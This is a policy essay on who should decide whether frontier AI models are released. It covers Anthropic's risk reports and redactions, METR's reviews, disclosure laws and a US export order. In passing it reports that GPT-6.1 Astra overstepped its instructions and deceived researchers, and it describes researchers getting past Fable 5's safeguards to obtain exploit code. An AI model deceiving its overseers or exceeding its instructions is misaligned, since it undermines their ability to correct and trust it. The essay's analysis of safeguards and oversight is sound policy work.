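The most valuable requirement is that Anthropic report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report and discuss whether its decisions about internal deployments between reports still look reasonable. This can bring out information that a system card written on launch day could not have included. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that these filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. It also downgraded the safety verdict that Anthropic had given itself in February.

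Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff give feedback on weaknesses in a draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy doesn't require them to publish this feedback, and the public version leaves it out.

Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include the law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since July 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, and the company aims to justify each one briefly. A full outside review is compulsory only if both the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the overall risk. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not yet done so when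 the August report appeared.

The rules for a compulsory review are fairly strong. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and must comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. But the timing limits their influence. They get the report up to a week after the board does, when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board looks at the report.

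### What METR saw, and what readers saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has examined Anthropic's safety evidence several times, on varying terms. In September 2026 METR (2026) summarised the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In November METR published a review of the report's part on automated research, along with a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

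| METR's work | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **September** | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could edit it | METR approved the final text |
| **October** | The internal version of the August report | Could redact or veto it | No redactions |
| **November** | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Heavy redactions in the longer assessment |

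The November work gave METR by far the deepest access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own measurements of them.

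METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the warning threshold, which it considered "plausible". Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as before, and this is plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

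Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in its private report and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

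METR was right, because its own benchmark estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and measurements that rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but it left out the doubt that its private report attached to the verdict of "not crossed". When a result is this close to a threshold, the record needs to include the estimate and its uncertainty as well as the verdict.

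On 8 July, a week before the report's cut-off date, Anthropic changed the threshold. It clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had been hard to define. Nothing suggests that this change decided the August verdict, but readers can ask whether it did because Anthropic's change log gives the date and the reason.

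METR's longer assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers could therefore check the benchmark analysis, where other reasonable assumptions gave a speed-up of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, but not the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two. METR's judgement that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up was equally hard to check.

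METR was unusually open about these limits. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and that this happened before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers who have to trust a reviewer's judgement need this kind of information.

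Five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. If Anthropic applies this conclusion to the models in its next risk report, heavy redactions would require a full outside review.

METR has previously changed what Anthropic publishes. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The case relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR (2026) then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report.

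### What the law requires

Until recently, companies kept and published such records voluntarily. Anthropic's policy is still voluntary, and the company uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond it. The rules in California, New York and the European Union differ mainly in who can see the evidence.

| Rules | For the public | For an authority | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
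| **California's SB 53** | Safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | Critical incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027** | Safety framework | Critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU code of practice** | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | A full report on each model, and serious incidents within 2–15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

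SB 53 imposes most of these duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary that includes the results of the risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it expects the incident to cause imminent death or serious injury. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from internal use, including the use of models it hasn't released to customers.

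California also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions long after the release. But the law doesn't require a developer to record most of the fields in Tern 2's file, such as dissent or the date it set a threshold.

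The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Later amendments replaced most of the bill's text with wording close to that of California's law, which has no such requirement. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the news site The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

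Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. But *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An annual audit will cover many releases, and some of the models may be out of use by then, so good records made at the time of each release will matter even more under this law than under California's.

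The EU's code comes closest to requiring a record like Tern 2's. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which sets the fines. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, the company must justify accepting the risk, identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including any outside input. It must also keep documentation of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years, though the public may see very little of the report or the documentation.

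The fines differ greatly in size. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, while a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. The American fines can add up over several violations, but by themselves they are unlikely to change a decision about a major launch. The prospect of a public case by a state attorney general may matter more.

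### Writing the reasons afterwards

A company can fill in every field of a release record and still produce a misleading one. If the chief executive decides on Monday to release a model and staff write down the reasons on Wednesday, they will naturally look for evidence that supports the decision. Each sentence they write may be accurate, but the record can still leave out what nearly changed the chief executive's mind.

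Dated records are the best protection against files written to justify a release already decided. Staff can set the threshold before testing, write down which results would block the release, and record objections before anyone approves it. An auditor can then look for decisions that went against the company's interests. If 40 consecutive files contain arguments for release and none contains a result that delayed one, either the company builds very safe models or its staff are writing the files to fit the launch dates.

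### Auditing the procedure

An auditor can easily confirm that Tern 2's developer set its threshold on 12 January and that the chief executive signed the form, but judging whether 95% was a sensible threshold is much harder. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and explicitly limits that review to procedure rather than substance.

In 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of lapses that shows what such a review can miss (Anthropic, 2026). The company had completed one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times and taking the best answer. The delay is easy to audit but hardly matters, whereas weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal.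 It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also means a purely procedural audit would find fewer lapses the following year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make structured, standardised claims that someone could verify or refute. An auditor can check the claim that "Tern 2 gave safe responses to at least 95% of these 1,000 attacks", but can offer little more than a second opinion on the claim that "Tern 2's risks are low". Agreeing on a few standard claims before Illinois's audits begin would make the audits far more useful.

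### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the alternative to publishing it is to give evaluators deep access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

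Anthropic can still redact that analysis, though, and its main reason is hard for outsiders to assess. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now the Responsible Scaling Officer, argued that the details METR had to leave out were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real safety reason if faster AI progress is itself dangerous. But a company would also want to hide such details from its competitors, so we can't tell from the argument which concern decided the matter. The sensitivity of the evidence can also change. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

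Showing the full evidence to someone with no commercial stake would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena it. A company could also publish the evidence after a delay. An estimate of algorithmic progress that might help a rival this month could be out of date in two years, and California law already requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from documents published under it. Delayed publication would come too late to affect the launch, but it would let outsiders assess METR's and Anthropic's judgement.

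### When honesty is a legal risk

A frank record can become evidence against the company that wrote it. If Tern 2 helps someone commit a crime, the victims' lawyers will want the page where the head of biology testing asked for two more weeks. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise staff to raise such doubts by phone. The written record would then show fewer concerns, and the next investigator would learn less from it.

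Disclosure laws can add to this pressure. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A dated record of what the company knew is a good way to prove that a mistaken statement qualifies for this exemption, though such a record is a legal risk if the company was careless.

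Aviation offers one way to reduce the conflict. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep an investigator's analysis of a release out of such lawsuits without hiding the test results from people the model had harmed.

### Staff who can compare the versions

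Employees can notice things that an auditor has no reason to look for. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. That choice matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and receives reports. At least one other recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to that officer, and a board member must be available for complaints about the officer's conduct. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter. In March 2026 it published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

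A quarterly update may come too late to affect a release. If an employee discovers on Tuesday that a test was faulty and the model comes out on Thursday, the report has two days to reach someone who can delay the release. Anthropic must notify the board promptly once it has confirmed a breach that poses a material safety risk, but confirming the breach may take more than two days.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and inform their officers and directors every quarter. These particular protections don't cover an engineer on another team who sees a colleague discard a bad result.

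Staff can check a public risk report only if they know what the company left out. Anthropic used to give the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to give it to at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred is still a lot of readers for a secret document, and any of them could object if the public version were misleading.

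People who aren't employees may be just as able to notice a fault. During the eleven months when the bioweapon filters were off in contractors' conversations, a contractor who tried a forbidden question could have found that nothing blocked it. Anthropic's policy describes its reporting process as being for staff. Opening it to contractors would be a simple way to learn of the next gap sooner.

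## Should the developer have the last word?

A release gate controls one company's models, but the public faces the risk from every company's models. Suppose six companies each have a model that could help someone build a weapon, and each company's gate has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. If the errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one model is released. If one company replaces its gate with a perfect one, it loses a product, but the chance falls only to 41%.

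### If one developer waits and the others don't

Anthropic used this reasoning when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Under the old policy, it had promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

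The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

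Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Amodei puts the leading American companies within a few months of each other, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision with Anthropic.

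OpenAI has had a narrower clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

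OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A careless release by another company could therefore make the group more lenient, and OpenAI would not have to announce anything.

The main objection to such clauses is that they weaken every company's gate together. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 99% of attacks, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 80%. If the three all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the fourth. Attacks on the three companies' models would then succeed 15 times as often. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because each company would apply it separately. A company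 might not consider a 5% increase in risk meaningful, but ten such increases compound to 63%.

A competitor clause can also raise standards. If a rival adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar expense, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily a delay. OpenAI's clause includes no similar promise.

The competition argument is much stronger for misuse than for misbehaviour by the model. If a rival already gives attackers help with a virus, withholding the same help achieves less, because an attacker needs only one source. But a model that deceives its users does them the same harm whether or not a rival sells a deceptive model too. Google's and Anthropic's models would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra any safer for OpenAI's customers. A company could still argue that it has to stay at the frontier to do safety research and influence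 its rivals. That may be true, but it could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

Waiting was also less damaging in 2026 than one would expect from the argument. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and released a successor within weeks, and Anthropic kept Mythos-level abilities from the public for months without falling behind. But both companies were already near the front, and a company about to lose its lead might be less willing to wait.

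### Right decision, wrong decider

Competition is also a reason to take the decision away from the companies. In the Transformer article *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. Jackson complained that the company had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and that when its agents accessed medical data held by the Australian government, it apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

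Jackson's broader argument, about incentives, would apply to any developer. The news that OpenAI had cancelled the model came a day before its DevDay event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were behind and had strong reasons to hurry. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

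GPT-6.1 is a poor example for this argument, because a regulator with a veto would have had nothing to do. GPT-6 Astra, which Jackson also mentions, is a better example, because the UK's AI Security Institute could publish its findings about the model's simulated attacks but had no power to stop the release.

One reader replied to Jackson that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. But an outside veto wouldn't force a company to release a model it considered unsafe. The company would lose the last word only when it wanted to release a model.

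A more serious reply is that developers know their models best. OpenAI's staff saw GPT-6.1 deceive them during internal use, which an outside evaluator with three days and a fixed set of tests might have missed. But outsiders can learn a lot if a company gives them access, as METR did in eleven weeks at Anthropic. And the people who know most about a model don't always decide whether to release it, as OpenAI's testers found when they had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

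Governments may lack the skill to do better. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen thought the hardest part of the American government's new system would be defining which models to review. Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, annotated the order in *Noteworthy* (2026) and pointed out that the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had lost about a third of its staff since 2025.

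Governments may also abuse the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power" and preferred voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). People on the left share the fear. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, imagined officials secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

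### What the American government did in 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. An earlier draft had set the limit at 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

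The framework covers little of what a release gate should check. CNAS noted that the framework left out biological risks and models that companies use only internally, and that it had no procedure for companies to dispute whether their models were covered.

Ten days later the government used a different power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

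The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

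Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter allowing this did not mention exemptions for Fable. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

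On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

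On the evidence Anthropic has published, the order against Fable looks like a false block, at least by the standard of marginal risk. A user who can get the same exploit from a much weaker model gains nothing by tricking Fable. Anthropic is not neutral, but it named the models it used, and it reported that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's best argument is that a bypass that works on an easy task might also work on a harder one, and that officials had no time to find out. That argument would justify a pause of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

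### What standard, what reasons and what appeal?

A company that loses a model to the government should be able to find out which rule it broke, see the evidence and ask someone else to review the decision. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do all of this.

| Government action | Standard | Reasons | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early-access framework** | Classified threshold for hacking ability | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | The order creates no right that a court could enforce |
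| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | No published threshold | No specific details in the letter | Negotiate, apply for a licence or sue |
| **GPT-5.6** | No published threshold | OpenAI mentioned only a request | Refuse, and risk a formal order |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new launches, because probably no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. This argument is persuasive because the government had not said how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

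The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a person who chats with Fable sees its answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of those answers. But the same rules exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though skilled people can sometimes recover the original code from it.

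Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic got a chance to fix the problem first, and who could decide to restore access. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

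The government gave little more explanation at the end of the dispute than at the beginning. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which credited Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not specify them. Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had been required to do. Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Other developers therefore cannot tell from this episode what would get their own models recalled.

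Officials reportedly finished the early-access framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, listed basic facts that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could directly affect safety by keeping Britain's AI Security Institute from testing models before launch, as the institute did with GPT-6 Astra.

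Conner calls the result a "de facto licensing system". The order rules out licensing, but the phrase fits. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company whose model worried the government, so its agreement to limit GPT-5.6 was voluntary only in a narrow sense. The arrangement lacks even the application form, deadline and written refusal that a real licensing system would have.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the June order as "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. Transformer later published Jackson's case against leaving decisions to companies. The two articles are consistent, since someone can want the government to have a veto and still object to how it used its power in June.

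### Proposals for an outside veto

Anthropic complied with the order but also asked for a law. In its statement of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

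The critics make a good case against the bill's test for blocking a release. If a court had to find a catastrophe more likely than not, the government could not stop a model with a 10% chance of causing one. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if a false release is no worse than a false block, and hardly anyone believes that when the release could cause a catastrophe. The bill would be much stronger if it defined "risk" to include a modest chance of disaster, so that definition matters more than the choice of court.

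The word "imminent" would exclude many other cases. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and deceived researchers, but it would be hard to prove that this was about to cause a catastrophe. If OpenAI had wanted to launch it anyway, the government would probably have failed to stop it in court. Developers would therefore have made the final decision on most of the models that companies held back in 2026. On the other hand, the test would have prevented the June order against Fable, at least if the court had accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

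Amodei's essay of 30 November went further in some respects. Besides mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, he proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories and giving the government power to block risky training. A veto over training would also cover dangers that arise before a model reaches a release gate. He also wanted the law to make developers wait longer than Anthropic now does before using a new model to help build later ones, though he opposed a general pause.

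David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies get rules that serve their own interests instead of the public's, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis. Anthropic already writes risk reports and has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a company starting from nothing.

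The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would most restrict the companies whose models speed up research the most, and Anthropic seems to be one of them. The October bill is better evidence for Sacks, because a high bar for blocking and fewer state laws would both help Anthropic. A proposal can still be a good idea even if it benefits the company that makes it. Congress could address the suspicion by exempting small developers and having people with no stake in any AI company write the tests.

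Conner's proposal concentrates on preventing abuse. Congress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure, allow the company to go to court, and perhaps keep the power to overrule the president. American law may require some of this anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include the protections that speech receives, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a film censor must carry the burden of proof, hold a film only briefly, and get a prompt decision from a court. A similar rule would suit AI models well, because it lets officials act quickly but makes it hard for them to restrict a model and then do nothing.

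### What the European Commission can do

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined.

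The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or to the source code. Before asking for any measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. This arrangement is much closer than the June order to what Anthropic and its critics in Congress wanted.

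The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before launch, so the developer still decides first whether to release it. A later recall works tolerably for a hosted model, but it comes too late once a model's weights are public.

The competition argument also applies to governments. A country that blocks its own companies' models may fall behind one that doesn't, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American restrictions could give Chinese developers an advantage. In its policy, Anthropic therefore asks countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Until they do, a government under competitive pressure may be as tempted as a company to accept a weak safety argument.

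### Which errors is each decider likely to make?

| | Developer | Independent evaluator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Sees training, internal use and failed versions | Skilled, but depends on access | Can compare companies and use secret intelligence, but may lack staff |
| **Incentives** | Earns money from release and bears little of the harm to strangers | Wants to be accurate, but also to be invited back | Fears blame for a disaster, and may favour friends or a national champion |
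| **Speed** | Hours or days | Days to months | Hours to block a model, weeks to restore it |
| **Legitimacy** | Owns the model, but the public didn't choose it | Trusted for facts, with no mandate to set acceptable risk | Strongest if it applies a public law that courts can review |
| **Likelier error** | False release | Missing a danger it had no time to find | False block, unless politics favours the launch |

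The developer tends towards false releases because it doesn't bear all the losses. In the earlier example, the company's own cut-off was 17%, although the right one for everyone was 2%. An outside veto is most useful for models between the two cut-offs, since the company would block any model above 17% itself and models below 2% should be released.

Officials, unlike developers, tend to have reason to be too cautious. They can expect public blame if they approve a model that later helps someone kill a thousand people, but they are seldom blamed for blocking a model needlessly. Their caution is useful when it offsets a company's optimism, but it could do a great deal of harm if every small update needed their approval.

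Independent evaluators are best placed to establish the facts because they neither sell the model nor run for office. They are less suited to deciding how much risk other people should bear, which is a political question that skill in testing models doesn't give them the right to answer. A veto would also make them the obvious target for pressure from companies, which can currently ignore their advice.

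A sensible division of authority would let the developer block any model, have evaluators test the few that might be catastrophic, and let the government stop the release of those few under a published standard. The government would have to give the company its evidence at once, and the hold would end after a week or two unless a court extended it. If this rule had applied in June, Anthropic would have received the Amazon report on the first day and could have shown a judge within days that its smallest models did the same thing. If a developer planned to publish a model's weights, the government would have to impose the hold before the launch.
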